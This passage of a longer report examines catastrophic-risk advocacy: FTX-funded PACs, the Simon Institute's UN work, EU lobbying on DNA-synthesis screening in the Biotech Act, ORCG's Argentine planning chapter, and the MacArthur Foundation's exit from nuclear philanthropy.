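Critics thought the pandemic groups were a cover for buying influence over cryptocurrency rules, as The Intercept's *FTX-Backed PACs Expand the Crypto Lobby in Congress* argued in 2022. FTX wanted Congress to make the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), rather than the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main crypto regulator. Sam publicly supported a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would do this. He also gave personally to members of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. Salame's committee spent more than $1.2 million supporting John Boozman, the Agriculture Committee's senior Republican.

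Some of the endorsements fit the charge. Protect Our Future spent nearly $1 million on Maxwell Frost in Florida, almost all of it after he announced a crypto advisory council for his campaign. It also backed Joshua Lafazan in New York, who had proposed a local crypto task force. Web3 Forward, a crypto industry PAC, spent money on 14 candidates, eight of whom Protect Our Future had endorsed. But both committees favored Democrats likely to win open seats, so their choices would have overlapped a good deal without any common plan. Stronger evidence would require comparing these candidates with similar Democrats whom Protect Our Future passed over.

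The best evidence that the PAC wasn't serving FTX's interests is its support for Flynn, who received 43% of its advertising money and avoided taking positions on crypto. A lobbyist for FTX would have had little reason to choose him. The PAC also spent nothing on Senate races. People who knew Sam told The Hill that Gabe, a former congressional aide, had driven its mission.

The brothers denied any crypto motive. Levine told The Intercept that the strategy was to support "champions for pandemic prevention" and to show other politicians that helping on the issue would win them allies for future campaigns. He defended support for Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman and outspoken supporter of the crypto industry, by listing Torres's work on vaccines and medical stockpiles. That may all be true, but a member who owed a seat partly to Sam's money would also have reason to feel grateful to him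 when a crypto bill came up.

Sam's own statements about his motives are weak evidence, because after FTX collapsed he admitted that he had secretly given as much to Republicans as to Democrats, according to Fortune (2023). The pandemic goal was probably sincere, at least for Gabe and the staff, and it was also useful to FTX.

### After the collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, three days after the midterm elections. Gabe resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics that month, and the group ended its lobbying contracts on Capitol Hill. *The Last Trace of Sam Bankman-Fried's Political Ambitions* reported in June 2024 that the group's federal campaign committee had raised nothing since 26 October 2022. Protect Our Future had $334,468 left at the end of 2022. The California consultants moved to other campaigns.

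In November 2023 a jury convicted Sam of seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. None of the counts concerned elections. Prosecutors had dropped a campaign finance charge because it was not among the offenses for which the Bahamas had agreed to extradite him. In *Biden's DOJ drops charges of political campaign violations*, Emmons treated the decision itself as a scandal. The jury still heard former employees testify that Sam had told them to use customers' cash for purposes that included political contributions.

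Two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Salame and Singh, pleaded guilty to campaign finance crimes. Salame admitted conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and defraud the FEC, along with a separate money-transmission offense, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. Singh, who cooperated with prosecutors, received no prison time. *Issue 69* of White's newsletter on the crypto industry lists both outcomes. Prosecutors said the two men had been straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own names. The FEC records are therefore a good guide to what the committees spent but not to who paid. The filings for American Dream Federal Action name Salame as its only donor, but much of the money probably came from Alameda. In August 2024 prosecutors also brought campaign finance charges against Salame's partner, Michelle Bond, a crypto lobbyist who had run for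 Congress in New York (Schwartz 2024, *Campaign finance charges against girlfriend of FTX exec show political fallout*).

Recovering the donations has been slow. White reported that in autumn 2024 the government was still negotiating with several large committees, including Senate Majority PAC and Future Forward, that had each received about $1 million to $2 million. The government could recover little from Protect Our Future, which had already paid nearly all its money to television stations, mail firms and consultants.

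The association with Sam has outlasted the groups. He has campaigned from prison for a pardon, which the White House says President Trump will not give him (Schwartz 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried is waging a social media campaign for a pardon*). In the 2026 elections, a super PAC backed by the AI industry used an old link to Sam against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety law (BeInCrypto). Gabe had co-hosted a fundraiser for Bores in 2022.

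Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but large sums never followed. The 2023 debt-ceiling deal took back about $27 billion in unspent pandemic relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Grows Against Debt Deal’s Covid Clawback Ahead of Vote*. In March 2024, Axios (2024) reported increases of $65 million for the agency that develops vaccines and treatments with industry, $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for medical supply chains. These totaled $90 million, or 0.3% of the original request, and the same package canceled another $4.3 billion of Covid-19 money. Renewal of the main preparedness law had also stalled. In 2025 the second Trump administration began cutting or closing many existing biodefense programs, according to Leader's Edge (2025).

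## The Simon Institute and the United Nations in Geneva

By July 2022 the FTX Future Fund had given $820,000 to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $380,000, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute. The institute's founders wanted diplomats and UN officials to understand catastrophic risks well enough to address them in the texts that governments negotiate.

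### How outsiders influence a UN text

Almost every government keeps a mission in Geneva, which also hosts the World Health Organization, the UN's disaster-risk office and the meetings of the treaty banning biological weapons. In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) gave other reasons for working there. Allied groups already worked on national policy in London and Washington, but hardly any worked with international bodies. Geneva's foundations held $17 billion, most of it unavailable to groups based elsewhere. Stauffer and Seifert had also lived in the city since 2014, which may have mattered as much.

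The UN General Assembly can vote, but it tries to reach consensus on major declarations, so one determined government can often get a sentence deleted. Outsiders therefore have the best chance of influencing a text early, when it is being drafted, usually by a secretariat (the permanent staff of a UN body) or by ambassadors chosen to lead the talks. Secretariats ask outside experts for reports because they cover more subjects than they have specialists for. Countries' missions to the UN are also short of people, and a small country may have only a few diplomats to follow dozens of organizations. Both have reason to welcome an outsider who offers a clear briefing, a draft paragraph or an introduction to the right scientist.

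Later texts also tend to reuse agreed wording. The first draft of the United Nations' *Political declaration of the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), a text on disaster risk, marked paragraphs with the numbers of the earlier resolutions they came from. Governments find it awkward to object to words they have already accepted, so a phrase on catastrophic risk that gets into one text can reappear in others for years, even if nobody acts on it.

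### Helping officials use what they have

Stauffer and Seifert named the institute after Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. Simon studied how people make decisions with limited knowledge and attention. Because officials' attention is limited too, the founders planned to offer them training, exercises and contact with researchers instead of more papers. One of their first projects was a three-hour exercise in which officials would respond to an outbreak of an engineered pathogen.

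They did not plan to make policy recommendations or run public campaigns. In the discussion below the announcement, Seifert argued that politicians under public pressure do whatever looks best at the time, so pressure helps only once somebody has a finished proposal, and he thought the movement had few of those. He also cited research, strongest for the United States, which found that advocates' success correlated with their connections and knowledge of institutions but not with the size of a campaign's budget. This reasonably supports working quietly with officials, although groups also gain connections by succeeding.

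The founders gave themselves until March 2023 to show first signs of impact, after which their board would decide whether the institute should continue. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist on the board, described the board's job as working out whether the founders were "visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases". The founders hoped, among other signs, to see officials apply what they had learned to their work. But Seifert expected most of the institute's impact to come 5 to 20 years later, so a two-year test could show little more than whether officials valued the help.

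### The first year

*Update on the Simon Institute*, which the founders of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published in spring 2022, covers the institute's first 12 months. The institute had received about CHF 144,000 (roughly $156,000), held 18 events with 504 attendees, produced 14 texts and built a database of 270 key contacts. Seifert was the only full-time employee. Stauffer spent at most 60% of a working week on the institute because the University of Geneva paid his salary.

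The institute trained far fewer than 504 officials. Five of the ten talks the founders listed were for effective altruism groups or for research centers and initiatives already concerned with existential risk. The founders did not say how many attendees worked for governments or the UN. The events closest to the institute's purpose were small. One was a two-day online workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge for about 30 people, half of them risk researchers and half people working on risk in international organizations.

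The Simon Institute also arranged a dinner during the biological weapons meeting of November 2021, where researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute met senior members of national delegations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, and a biosecurity grantmaker who shared the founders' longtermist views told them it had been worth about $50,000. This estimate suggests that the movement's researchers and funders badly wanted such introductions, but it is much weaker evidence of what the diplomats gained or whether any delegation changed its position.

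Other plans failed. Covid-19 moved most events online, a format that did not suit the long training sessions. The pandemic exercise was hard to stage because diplomats were busy and many would have needed security clearance. The founders concluded that they should take the training to the missions. Journals rejected two of the three papers the founders submitted, and *Complexity* accepted the third.

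Raising money was also harder than the founders had expected. They sent EA Funds six proposals for about $600,000 in total and received $46,000. The funders worried that a public-facing group with a short track record might do harm in international policy, and the founders agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. The Swiss government agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on international law and existential risk.

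The most useful lessons were about language. The founders found that talk of existential risk put off officials who wanted to concentrate on progress, and that many saw the proposed solutions as technological utopianism. Some asked why they should worry about unlikely events when what was already happening seemed dangerous enough. The institute also had to adapt to each UN body's vocabulary, such as security, development or human rights, which the founders admitted could cause confusion. They found it easier to start from Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine and ask how much worse things could get.

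### Two reports for the UN's disaster-risk office

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) looks after the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk that runs until 2030. The framework covers technological and biological hazards, but most work under it has dealt with natural ones. The institute could therefore ask governments to apply an agreement they had already made, which is much easier than asking them for a new one.

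UNDRR and the International Science Council said after the workshop with Cambridge that they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. A critic who commented on the first-year review called such a statement "extremely non-committal". But in 2022 UNDRR asked the institute for a study of existential risk as part of the framework's midterm review. This request is the best evidence that the institute's early meetings had an effect. The workshop may not have been what prompted it, since Stauffer also spoke twice on emerging technology at UNDRR's main conference that May.

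The 61-page study, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), covered biotechnology and AI. It included 30 strategies for governing them, so the institute was now writing the kind of proposals its founders had meant to leave to others. The study also made the strong claim that there was growing evidence that technology was making an existential catastrophe more likely. A year later, RAND's assessment for the US government was more cautious about both AI and engineered pandemics.

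The review's main report, published in March 2023, cited the study several times and mentioned existential risks and advanced AI, according to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The study was one of many contributions, and the United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023) thanked 75 governments, 25 UN organizations and 26 groups of other interested parties for contributing. The institute searched the governments' own reports and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. Stauffer took this as a sign of neglect, and he was probably right, but governments also had more immediate problems. Fewer than half of the countries reporting on the framework's targets had risk information they could act on, and donors spent 50 cents on action before a disaster for every $100 of development aid.

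In May 2023 the General Assembly held a high-level meeting on the review in New York. Stauffer told delegates that they needed no new framework or process, only the political will to use the existing one, and that companies had to be involved because most technological risk starts with them. India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, accepted that AI carried risks but compared it with nuclear energy and the internet, and asked whether governments wanted to make people fear that it could destroy the world. The official summary noted that panelists had encouraged disaster specialists to adopt ways of managing technological risk. Stauffer was a panelist, so this was partly the institute's own advice. Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the High-Level Midterm Review* (2023) without a vote.

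The institute's second UN report carried more authority because a UNDRR official, Jenty Kirsch-Wood, helped write it, and UNDRR published it in September 2023 with the International Science Council, the Cambridge center and the institute. *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues 2023) reviewed an existing list of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It treated climate change and AI as forces that make other hazards worse. Using an existing list probably made the subject easier for officials to accept, because they could treat extreme risks as the extreme end of the hazards they already worked on. The contacts continued, and two of the co-authors, Sundaram and Mani, thanked Stauffer and Kirsch-Wood for their help with a 2025 review written for UNDRR and the International Science Council.

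### From "Our Common Agenda" to the Pact for the Future

UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for reforming international cooperation, in September 2021. The page for UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* quotes his statement that extreme, catastrophic or even existential risks were present on several fronts, and that an effort was "warranted to better define and identify" them. The institute's founders wrote that Toby Ord and staff from the Cambridge center and the Future of Life Institute had helped introduce the idea through personal contacts in Guterres's office, and the institute did not claim credit for the wording.

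The founders saw the follow-up as their best opportunity. By their count, 17 of the plan's 69 proposals were directly relevant to their goals, and they reported that Guterres's office had asked them to contribute. They meant to brief his advisory board, supply research for a new UN report on global risks and build an alliance of supportive governments. They wanted about CHF 4 million for this work until 2025. By July 2022 they had about $1.2 million from the two funders, nearly twice what they needed to keep themselves employed for two years but far less than the CHF 4 million. The UN later published the risk report, based on data from 2024, as the *UN Global Risk Report*, which traces the idea to *Our Common Agenda*.

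The main target was the Summit of the Future, which the UN had planned for September 2023 and held a year later. Governments adopted the Pact for the Future there, with the Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations as annexes. The governments had gone through five drafts, and any of them could ask for a deletion. The text became much shorter and more general in the process, according to the International Environment Forum's *Summit of the Future*.

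The reference to catastrophic risk stayed in the text throughout this process, and its wording became slightly firmer. The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia, who led the talks, wrote in the first draft of January 2024 that humanity faced a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. The final version drops "potentially", and in it world leaders declare that they are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", many of which result from human choices.

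But the sentence is in the Pact's introduction and commits nobody to anything. The Pact also doesn't define "existential". Small island states have long used the word for rising seas that could end them as countries, and diplomats may accept it in that sense without having human extinction in mind. If an advocate quotes the sentence to a government, the government can reasonably reply that it had climate change in mind.

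The Pact's commitments weakened more than its introduction improved. In 2023 Guterres had asked for standing authority to automatically convene governments, UN agencies and companies when a major global shock occurred, through what he called an Emergency Platform. In the Pact, governments asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the response to such shocks, within existing powers and in consultation with them. The United Nations University's *What could the Pact for the Future mean for Geneva?* called this commitment necessarily open-ended, because nobody knows what the next shock will be. But an agreed procedure would have been valuable for the same reason.

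In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments promised to take a longer view. Adam Day and Sophie Buddenhorn of the United Nations University thought this would mean, in practice, more work on foresight and perhaps national commissioners for future generations.

The institute had a smaller part in the Pact than in the Sendai review. By 2024 it had narrowed its work to AI, and it concentrated on the Global Digital Compact, according to Digital Watch. Its influence on the UN texts is easiest to document in those that did not need governments' agreement. It wrote one report for UNDRR and co-wrote another. When governments negotiated, it was one of a great many voices, and about 10,000 people from civil society came to New York in the days before the summit.

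### Whether the UN is worth the effort

The critic of the first-year review asked a more basic question, "Does the UN actually matter?" He pointed out that the United States and Russia had negotiated New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, outside the UN, and that the Biological Weapons Convention had a tiny budget. The treaty is weaker evidence than it seems, because American and Russian negotiators did much of their work on it in Geneva, which fits the founders' argument that the city offers governments neutral ground. The budget is a stronger objection, because the governments that set it are the same ones whose declarations the institute hoped to influence.

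Consensus texts are not binding, and governments give up little by agreeing to them. Even so, Russia tried to block the Pact at the last minute, and the Assembly overruled it by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The International Environment Forum judged the final text to be mostly a compilation of existing commitments. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) was more hopeful. It checked 452 indicators for 40 of the Pact's 56 actions and found some progress on more than half. But some of these indicators would probably have improved without the Pact, and the researchers, who want it to succeed, left the response to global shocks out of the ten commitments they would present as its main achievements.

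The UN is also short of money. The Stimson Center describes an extreme liquidity crisis and says development aid fell 23.1% from 2024 to 2025. Day and Buddenhorn proposed two small new UN offices in Geneva to help carry out the Pact, but conceded that skeptics who objected to the cost might be right. While the UN is cutting its existing work, it is unlikely to start much new work on risks that have not yet caused any damage.

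The hardest problem may be working out what the institute itself achieved. The critic noted that it did almost everything jointly with others, which made its own contribution impossible to separate. The founders had described their estimates of what would have happened without them as educated guesses at best. Some of their supporters inside the UN and national governments could not be named publicly, so outsiders cannot check what those people did. The critic still thought that funding the institute made sense as a bet with a small chance of a large benefit, and he later wrote that he had set an inhumanly high bar.

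Seifert thanked him but did not answer in detail, because he thought his time was better spent elsewhere. He said the institute had secured about two years of funding. The founders had given their main reply in the announcement and the review, where they argued that international texts shape national priorities, sometimes lead to binding law and give advocates in each country something to cite. This is plausible, and the reuse of agreed wording at the UN partly supports it, but the founders offered no example of a government that had reduced a catastrophic risk because of a phrase in a UN declaration.

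Future negotiations could still produce wording on engineered pandemics or volcanic eruptions. Governments are due to review the Pact by September 2028, and both the Sendai Framework and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's list of development targets, run out in 2030. Seifert had named the reassessment of those goals as a possible milestone for the institute. But the institute, which knows these negotiations well, has since turned to AI, so another group may have to press for the wording. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* grant, worth $1,461,194 over two years, came from its program on AI risk.

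## Advocates in Brussels and other European capitals

European Union regulations are binding law in all 27 member states, so advocates can win more in Brussels than at the UN, but few of them work there. The French government's planning office, HCSP (2026), counted about 700 think tanks on the EU's lobbying register, about 100 of them based in Brussels. Only a handful deal with catastrophic risk, and they work mainly on AI and biotechnology.

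### Who makes the rules

Nearly all EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, whereas a US senator who likes an advocate's idea can introduce a bill the same day. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, then amend the proposal. Under the usual procedure, set out in the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, the two have an equal say. As at the UN, advocates have the best chance early, while officials are drafting the proposal and asking for public comments. After that, they try to persuade the rapporteurs, who steer a bill through Parliament, and officials in national ministries, so part of the lobbying on EU law takes place in capitals such as Berlin, Madrid and Vienna.

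A group's choice of subject matters as much as its timing, because the EU has more power in some fields than in others. The EU treaties leave civil protection to the member states. The Commission can coordinate help after a disaster and pay for shared equipment, but EU law cannot harmonize national rules in this field. A European version of the 2022 US law, which requires plans and exercises, would probably have to pass in each national parliament. The EU has much stronger powers over goods sold across borders, so a group seeking binding European rules on a catastrophic risk does best to focus on a product that carries that risk.

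Brussels has no single office responsible for extreme risks and no equivalent of the Cabinet Office team that runs Britain's national risk assessment. The Centre for Future Generations proposed a body to coordinate only the security of biological manufacturing, and even that would include the EU's cybersecurity agency, its medicines regulator, its health emergency authority and the Commission's home affairs department.

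Groups must join the EU's lobbying register, the Transparency Register, to meet senior Commission officials, but their entries are a poor measure of how much they lobby. A company declares what it spends on lobbying the EU, while a think tank declares its whole worldwide budget. In Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, Transparency International says that comparing the two figures is misleading.

### The groups

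The Centre for Future Generations covers the widest range of subjects of the Brussels groups and has its own biotechnology team. Pour Demain, which began in Switzerland and also works in Brussels, has programs on AI and biosecurity. Laurent Bächler runs the biosecurity program from Belgium. AI and biosecurity increasingly overlap. According to Longterm Wiki, Pour Demain and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health co-hosted an event on how to stop AI models from helping cause large biological disasters.

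The Existential Risk Observatory, which Otto Barten founded in Amsterdam in 2021, focuses more on the public than on officials. It writes newspaper articles, holds debates and surveys what people know about the risk of human extinction. Its main policy proposal is a treaty on AI.

The Spanish-speaking group Riesgos Catastróficos Globales now calls itself the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG). It says it began in February 2023, and seven people signed its first-year review. It works in Spain and Latin America and takes part in EU consultations. It has kept more of its work outside AI than the other groups have.

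### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending a company a genetic sequence as a text file. The company builds the molecule and ships it. Someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and join them in a laboratory. To prevent this, a company can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. More than 40 companies screen their orders voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But no European law regulates these purchases, as Euronews (2026) reported in June. Screening costs money, so companies that skip it can charge less, and a customer with something to hide can look for one of them.

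In early 2025 the Commission asked for comments on a new internal security strategy. Sixteen people answered together. Acevedo-Rocha, Bächler, Bratlie and colleagues, in *Internal Security Strategy Consultation Feedback*, asked for four main things:

- Every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU would have to check its orders, under common standards for verifying customers.
- Companies would report suspicious orders, and Europol, the EU's police agency, would be involved.
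- A permanent expert group inside the Commission would watch for new biological dangers.
- Outside experts would test whether the most powerful AI models could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

They pointed out that existing controls cover the complete DNA of some dangerous agents, such as anthrax, but usually not fragments of it. They also quoted a World Health Organization committee's warning that undergraduates with the right DNA could reassemble the smallpox virus in a simple laboratory.

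Eight of the 16 signatories came from advocacy groups or funders in this field, including Pour Demain, the Centre for Future Generations and ORCG. Cassidy Nelson, who signed for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Piers Millett, who signed for a biosecurity organization in Switzerland, had given evidence together to the House of Lords inquiry. But three signatories came from the DNA industry, including James Diggans, the chair of the consortium. Companies that already pay for screening gain if the law makes their competitors pay too.

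Advocates pursued their goals through the European Biotech Act, a planned law with a different purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised it in 2024 to help companies bring products from the laboratory to the market. In June 2025 the Parliament's industry committee backed a non-binding report on biotechnology by 53 votes to 11, with 6 abstentions (European Parliament, *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors*). Its rapporteur, Hildegard Bentele, called for leaner regulation and shorter approval procedures. Because the Commission already planned to legislate, advocates needed only a few articles in a bill about competitiveness, much as the sponsors of the US catastrophic risk bill had needed a place in the defense act.

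The Commission opened a public consultation on 4 August 2025. The think tank Centre for Future Generations replied with its *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act*, which was mostly about manufacturing. Its three priorities were shared pilot plants, spare factory capacity for emergencies, and rules suited to production run by AI. The fourth section, on biosecurity, asked for threat modeling and access controls as conditions of EU funding and licenses, and asked the EU to promote consistent worldwide standards for screening DNA. This request was softer than the compulsory checks that Ashley Noriega, the think tank's senior biotechnology officer, had endorsed earlier in the year.

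The United States makes DNA order screening a condition of federal research funding. In Science|Business' *EU urged to consider DNA order screening to prevent an engineered pandemic*, Velislava Petrova, the think tank's biotechnology director, questioned whether this incentive was enough, since a company with only private customers could ignore it.

The Commission's proposal, published on 16 December 2025, creates an EU-wide framework for what it calls "biotechnology products of concern", which include synthetic DNA and RNA. According to the EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other organized interests, an annex lists the sensitive technologies and sequences that would come under control measures and have to be traceable. The proposal therefore includes the 16 signatories' central request, to replace voluntary rules with European ones. Their request about testing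 AI models belonged more naturally under the AI Act.

It is much harder to say whether the signatories are the reason the bill covers DNA screening. The European Commission argues in its *European Biotech Act* (2025) that different or missing national screening rules raise companies' compliance costs, put competitors on an unequal footing and weaken prevention. Two of these three reasons are commercial, and they match what the industry wanted. The Commission mentions "significant health threats" from misuse but makes no argument about civilization or extinction. It could also look to Britain and the United States, which had both published screening rules or guidance in 2024. The advocates probably helped by keeping a detailed request in front of officials at the right moment, and the joint submission shows that they had allies whom the Commission already listened to. But a 2025 biotechnology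 bill might well have included something on DNA orders without them.

The advisory committee went further than the catastrophic-risk groups. It strongly recommended treating these products like drug precursors, which are chemicals with legal uses that can also be made into illegal drugs, and licensing the end users who receive them. This would close a gap in screening, because a company can judge a customer only by what it can check. It would also mean more paperwork for thousands of ordinary laboratories.

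### What has happened to the text since

Most of the argument over the bill has been about other things. EU Reporter calls a 12-month extension of drug makers' protection certificates, which prolong a monopoly after a patent expires, one of the bill's most contested parts. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reports that governments are also divided over it. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reports that on the same day in June, health ministers did agree on a companion directive about modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs.

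Members of the European Parliament have tabled at least 857 amendments, going by the numbering in the Parliament's *Amendments 603*. The rapporteurs want to extend much of the Act from health to all biotechnology, and to change "may" to "shall" in several sentences about EU programs supporting the sector, according to a summary by AseBio (2026), the Spanish biotechnology industry association. The Commission had planned to cover the rest of biotechnology in a second Act later in 2026, according to *European biotech act*, a note from the Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). A wider bill gives governments more to disagree about, and the rules on DNA have to wait until they settle the rest.

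The Act was still a proposal on 7 October 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it. All parties welcomed its aims, but members worried about red tape, laboratory-grown meat and competition for skilled staff, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). One member cited a joint statement by the Austrian federal states, which warned that giving the Commission ever more powers would erode the powers of member states and regions.

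Politicians care little about the DNA rules. This helps the advocates in one way, because no large lobby has made defeating the rules a priority, but it also leaves the rules with few defenders if negotiators need something to trade. If the Act passes, someone will still have to keep the list of dangerous sequences current and check that companies comply.

### From the US law to a chapter in an Argentine manual

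ORCG grew out of a project that Juan García, Jaime Sevilla and Ángela María Aristizábal started during the Covid-19 pandemic. They aimed to publish reliable material in Spanish on global catastrophic risks and to work with Spanish officials to find and fix gaps in the country's risk management.

The US law of December 2022 gave them a model. In March 2023, *Global catastrophic risks law approved in the United States* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2023) recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws. It described the US law as the first time a nation had undertaken a detailed analysis of these risks, which was premature because the law had only ordered the analysis. A reader pointed out that the post linked to the original bill, which negotiators had since changed. The group replied that its full article in Spanish described the final law correctly.

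No Spanish-speaking country appears to have passed such a law. In Spain, the group's published work soon concentrated on AI. Its 2023 publications included a report on managing AI risks in Spain, proposals for the country's AI testing scheme and a position paper on the EU's AI Act. In its reviews of 2023 and 2024, ORCG did not claim any change to Spain's general disaster planning. Spanish regions run much of civil protection, so a national law would have needed their cooperation.

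The group got further in Argentina, which was drafting a national plan for disaster risk reduction for 2024 to 2030. ORCG offered officials a chapter for the plan instead of asking for a new law. The chapter covered food supplies during a nuclear winter or the similar cooling after a huge volcanic eruption. ORCG had studied the question with ALLFED, a group that researches how to feed people after such disasters. They found that harvests would fall so far that Argentina, a major food exporter, could face famine. If it adapted its food system in time, however, it could feed itself and still export significant amounts to its neighbors. These findings rest on models, and nobody has tested such a change on a national scale. But they gave officials a practical reason to plan, because the measures would have to be ready before the disaster.

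*Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues, 2023) presents the chapter as support for the national plan, but claims less in its details. Officials put the chapter into the working manual of one technical commission, which deals with information and risk scenarios, and ORCG's list of publications describes the text as an internal government document. Planners can find the scenario in the manual, but it gives no ministry a duty or a budget. Javier Milei, who had promised deep cuts to the state, became president four days before the recap appeared, and it is unclear whether anyone has used the chapter since.

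Still, this is a real result for a small group in its first year. The method was sensible because disaster officials already had to write a plan and ORCG had contacts with the regional office of the UN's disaster-risk agency. In 2024 ORCG published a new edition of its report on Latin America, with a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico. It also surveyed professionals in nine countries about laboratory safety, and they named training and stronger regulation as their main needs. Both projects are ways of becoming known to officials, but neither has yet led to a policy.

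ORCG (2024) reported that its AI work had funding through 2025, but that a shortage of resources put its work on other subjects at risk.

### How much is left apart from AI

Nobody in Brussels lobbies on catastrophic risk as a whole the way Global Shield does in Washington. The Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain work on particular technologies, and outside AI they mainly press for rules on biosecurity. Even their biosecurity work overlaps with AI, as in the joint submission's request for tests of AI models. Neither group regularly lobbies on nuclear winter, supervolcanoes or the failure of several systems at once.

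The EU has nevertheless moved toward general preparedness. In March 2025 the Commission published an all-hazards strategy in which it asked households to be able to manage alone for at least 72 hours and promised a Europe-wide assessment of risks and threats. The strategy followed a report that the Commission had requested from Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland. The main reasons for it were Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the catastrophic-risk groups probably had little influence. The promised assessment is the nearest European equivalent to the one Congress ordered in 2022. The officials who will decide whether it covers the worst cases have heard from these groups mostly about AI and DNA.

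## Nuclear policy after the MacArthur Foundation withdrew

Private donors were paying for work on nuclear war decades before effective altruism existed. By 2015 the field had institutes, fellowships and treaty specialists, many of which depended on the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation had given $460 million over three decades and gave another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges* page. In 2021 it announced that it was leaving the field, and donors close to effective altruism took over part of its role.

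### A small field with one large funder

Philanthropists worldwide spend about $45 million a year on reducing nuclear risk. The United States plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade, according to *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a page from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. That is about 2,100 times as much per year.

Nobody knows exactly how much private donors gave to nuclear security each year. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimates about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur. The estimate is based on a grants database kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of foundations that Alexandra Toma ran. Her analysis had a small connection to the newcomers, as the Patient Philanthropy Fund paid $2,000 for it on Founders Pledge's advice (Founders Pledge, *Explaining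 a small PPF grant on nuclear security*).

*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, includes yearly totals from the funders' database. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, later estimated in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (2024) that MacArthur's exit had cut annual funding from $50 million to $30 million.

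| Period | Private funding for nuclear issues | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million | Manifold |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | Manifold |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | Manifold |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | Manifold |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | Manifold |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | Manifold |
| Typical year before the exit | $47 million | Toma |
| After the exit, as of 2024 | $30 million | Todd |
| 2026 | About $45 million | Longview Philanthropy |

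The swings are probably partly due to bookkeeping, because a large multi-year grant can be counted entirely in one year and foundations report recent grants late. Counts also conflict. When Longview entered the field, it put total funding for 2018 at only $51.9 million, with 54% from MacArthur. MacArthur's share therefore ranged from about a third to just over half, depending on the year and the count.

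### Why MacArthur left

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", programs with a time limit and a midpoint review. The nuclear program focused on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb. It was badly timed, since President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. An outside evaluation then found no clear way for the strategy to achieve its goals.

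MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding nuclear work and announced the decision in February 2021. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation "did not see a line of sight" to achieving its goals in the time available. That doesn't explain why MacArthur dropped nuclear funding entirely instead of trying a different approach, and Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large non-profit in Washington, complained that the foundation had never explained this.

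The foundation set aside about $30 million for a last round. It made its final grant decisions in June 2022, planned its last payments for the end of 2023 and expected all projects to finish by mid-2024, according to Kalionzes and Schlater, in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) shows where most of the money went:

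- $12.8 million kept ten of the field's main organizations running.
- $5.5 million went toward bringing in new people, especially from groups the field had excluded.
- $4.3 million paid for research questioning deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack.
- $3.1 million went to work on the security risks of building more nuclear power stations.

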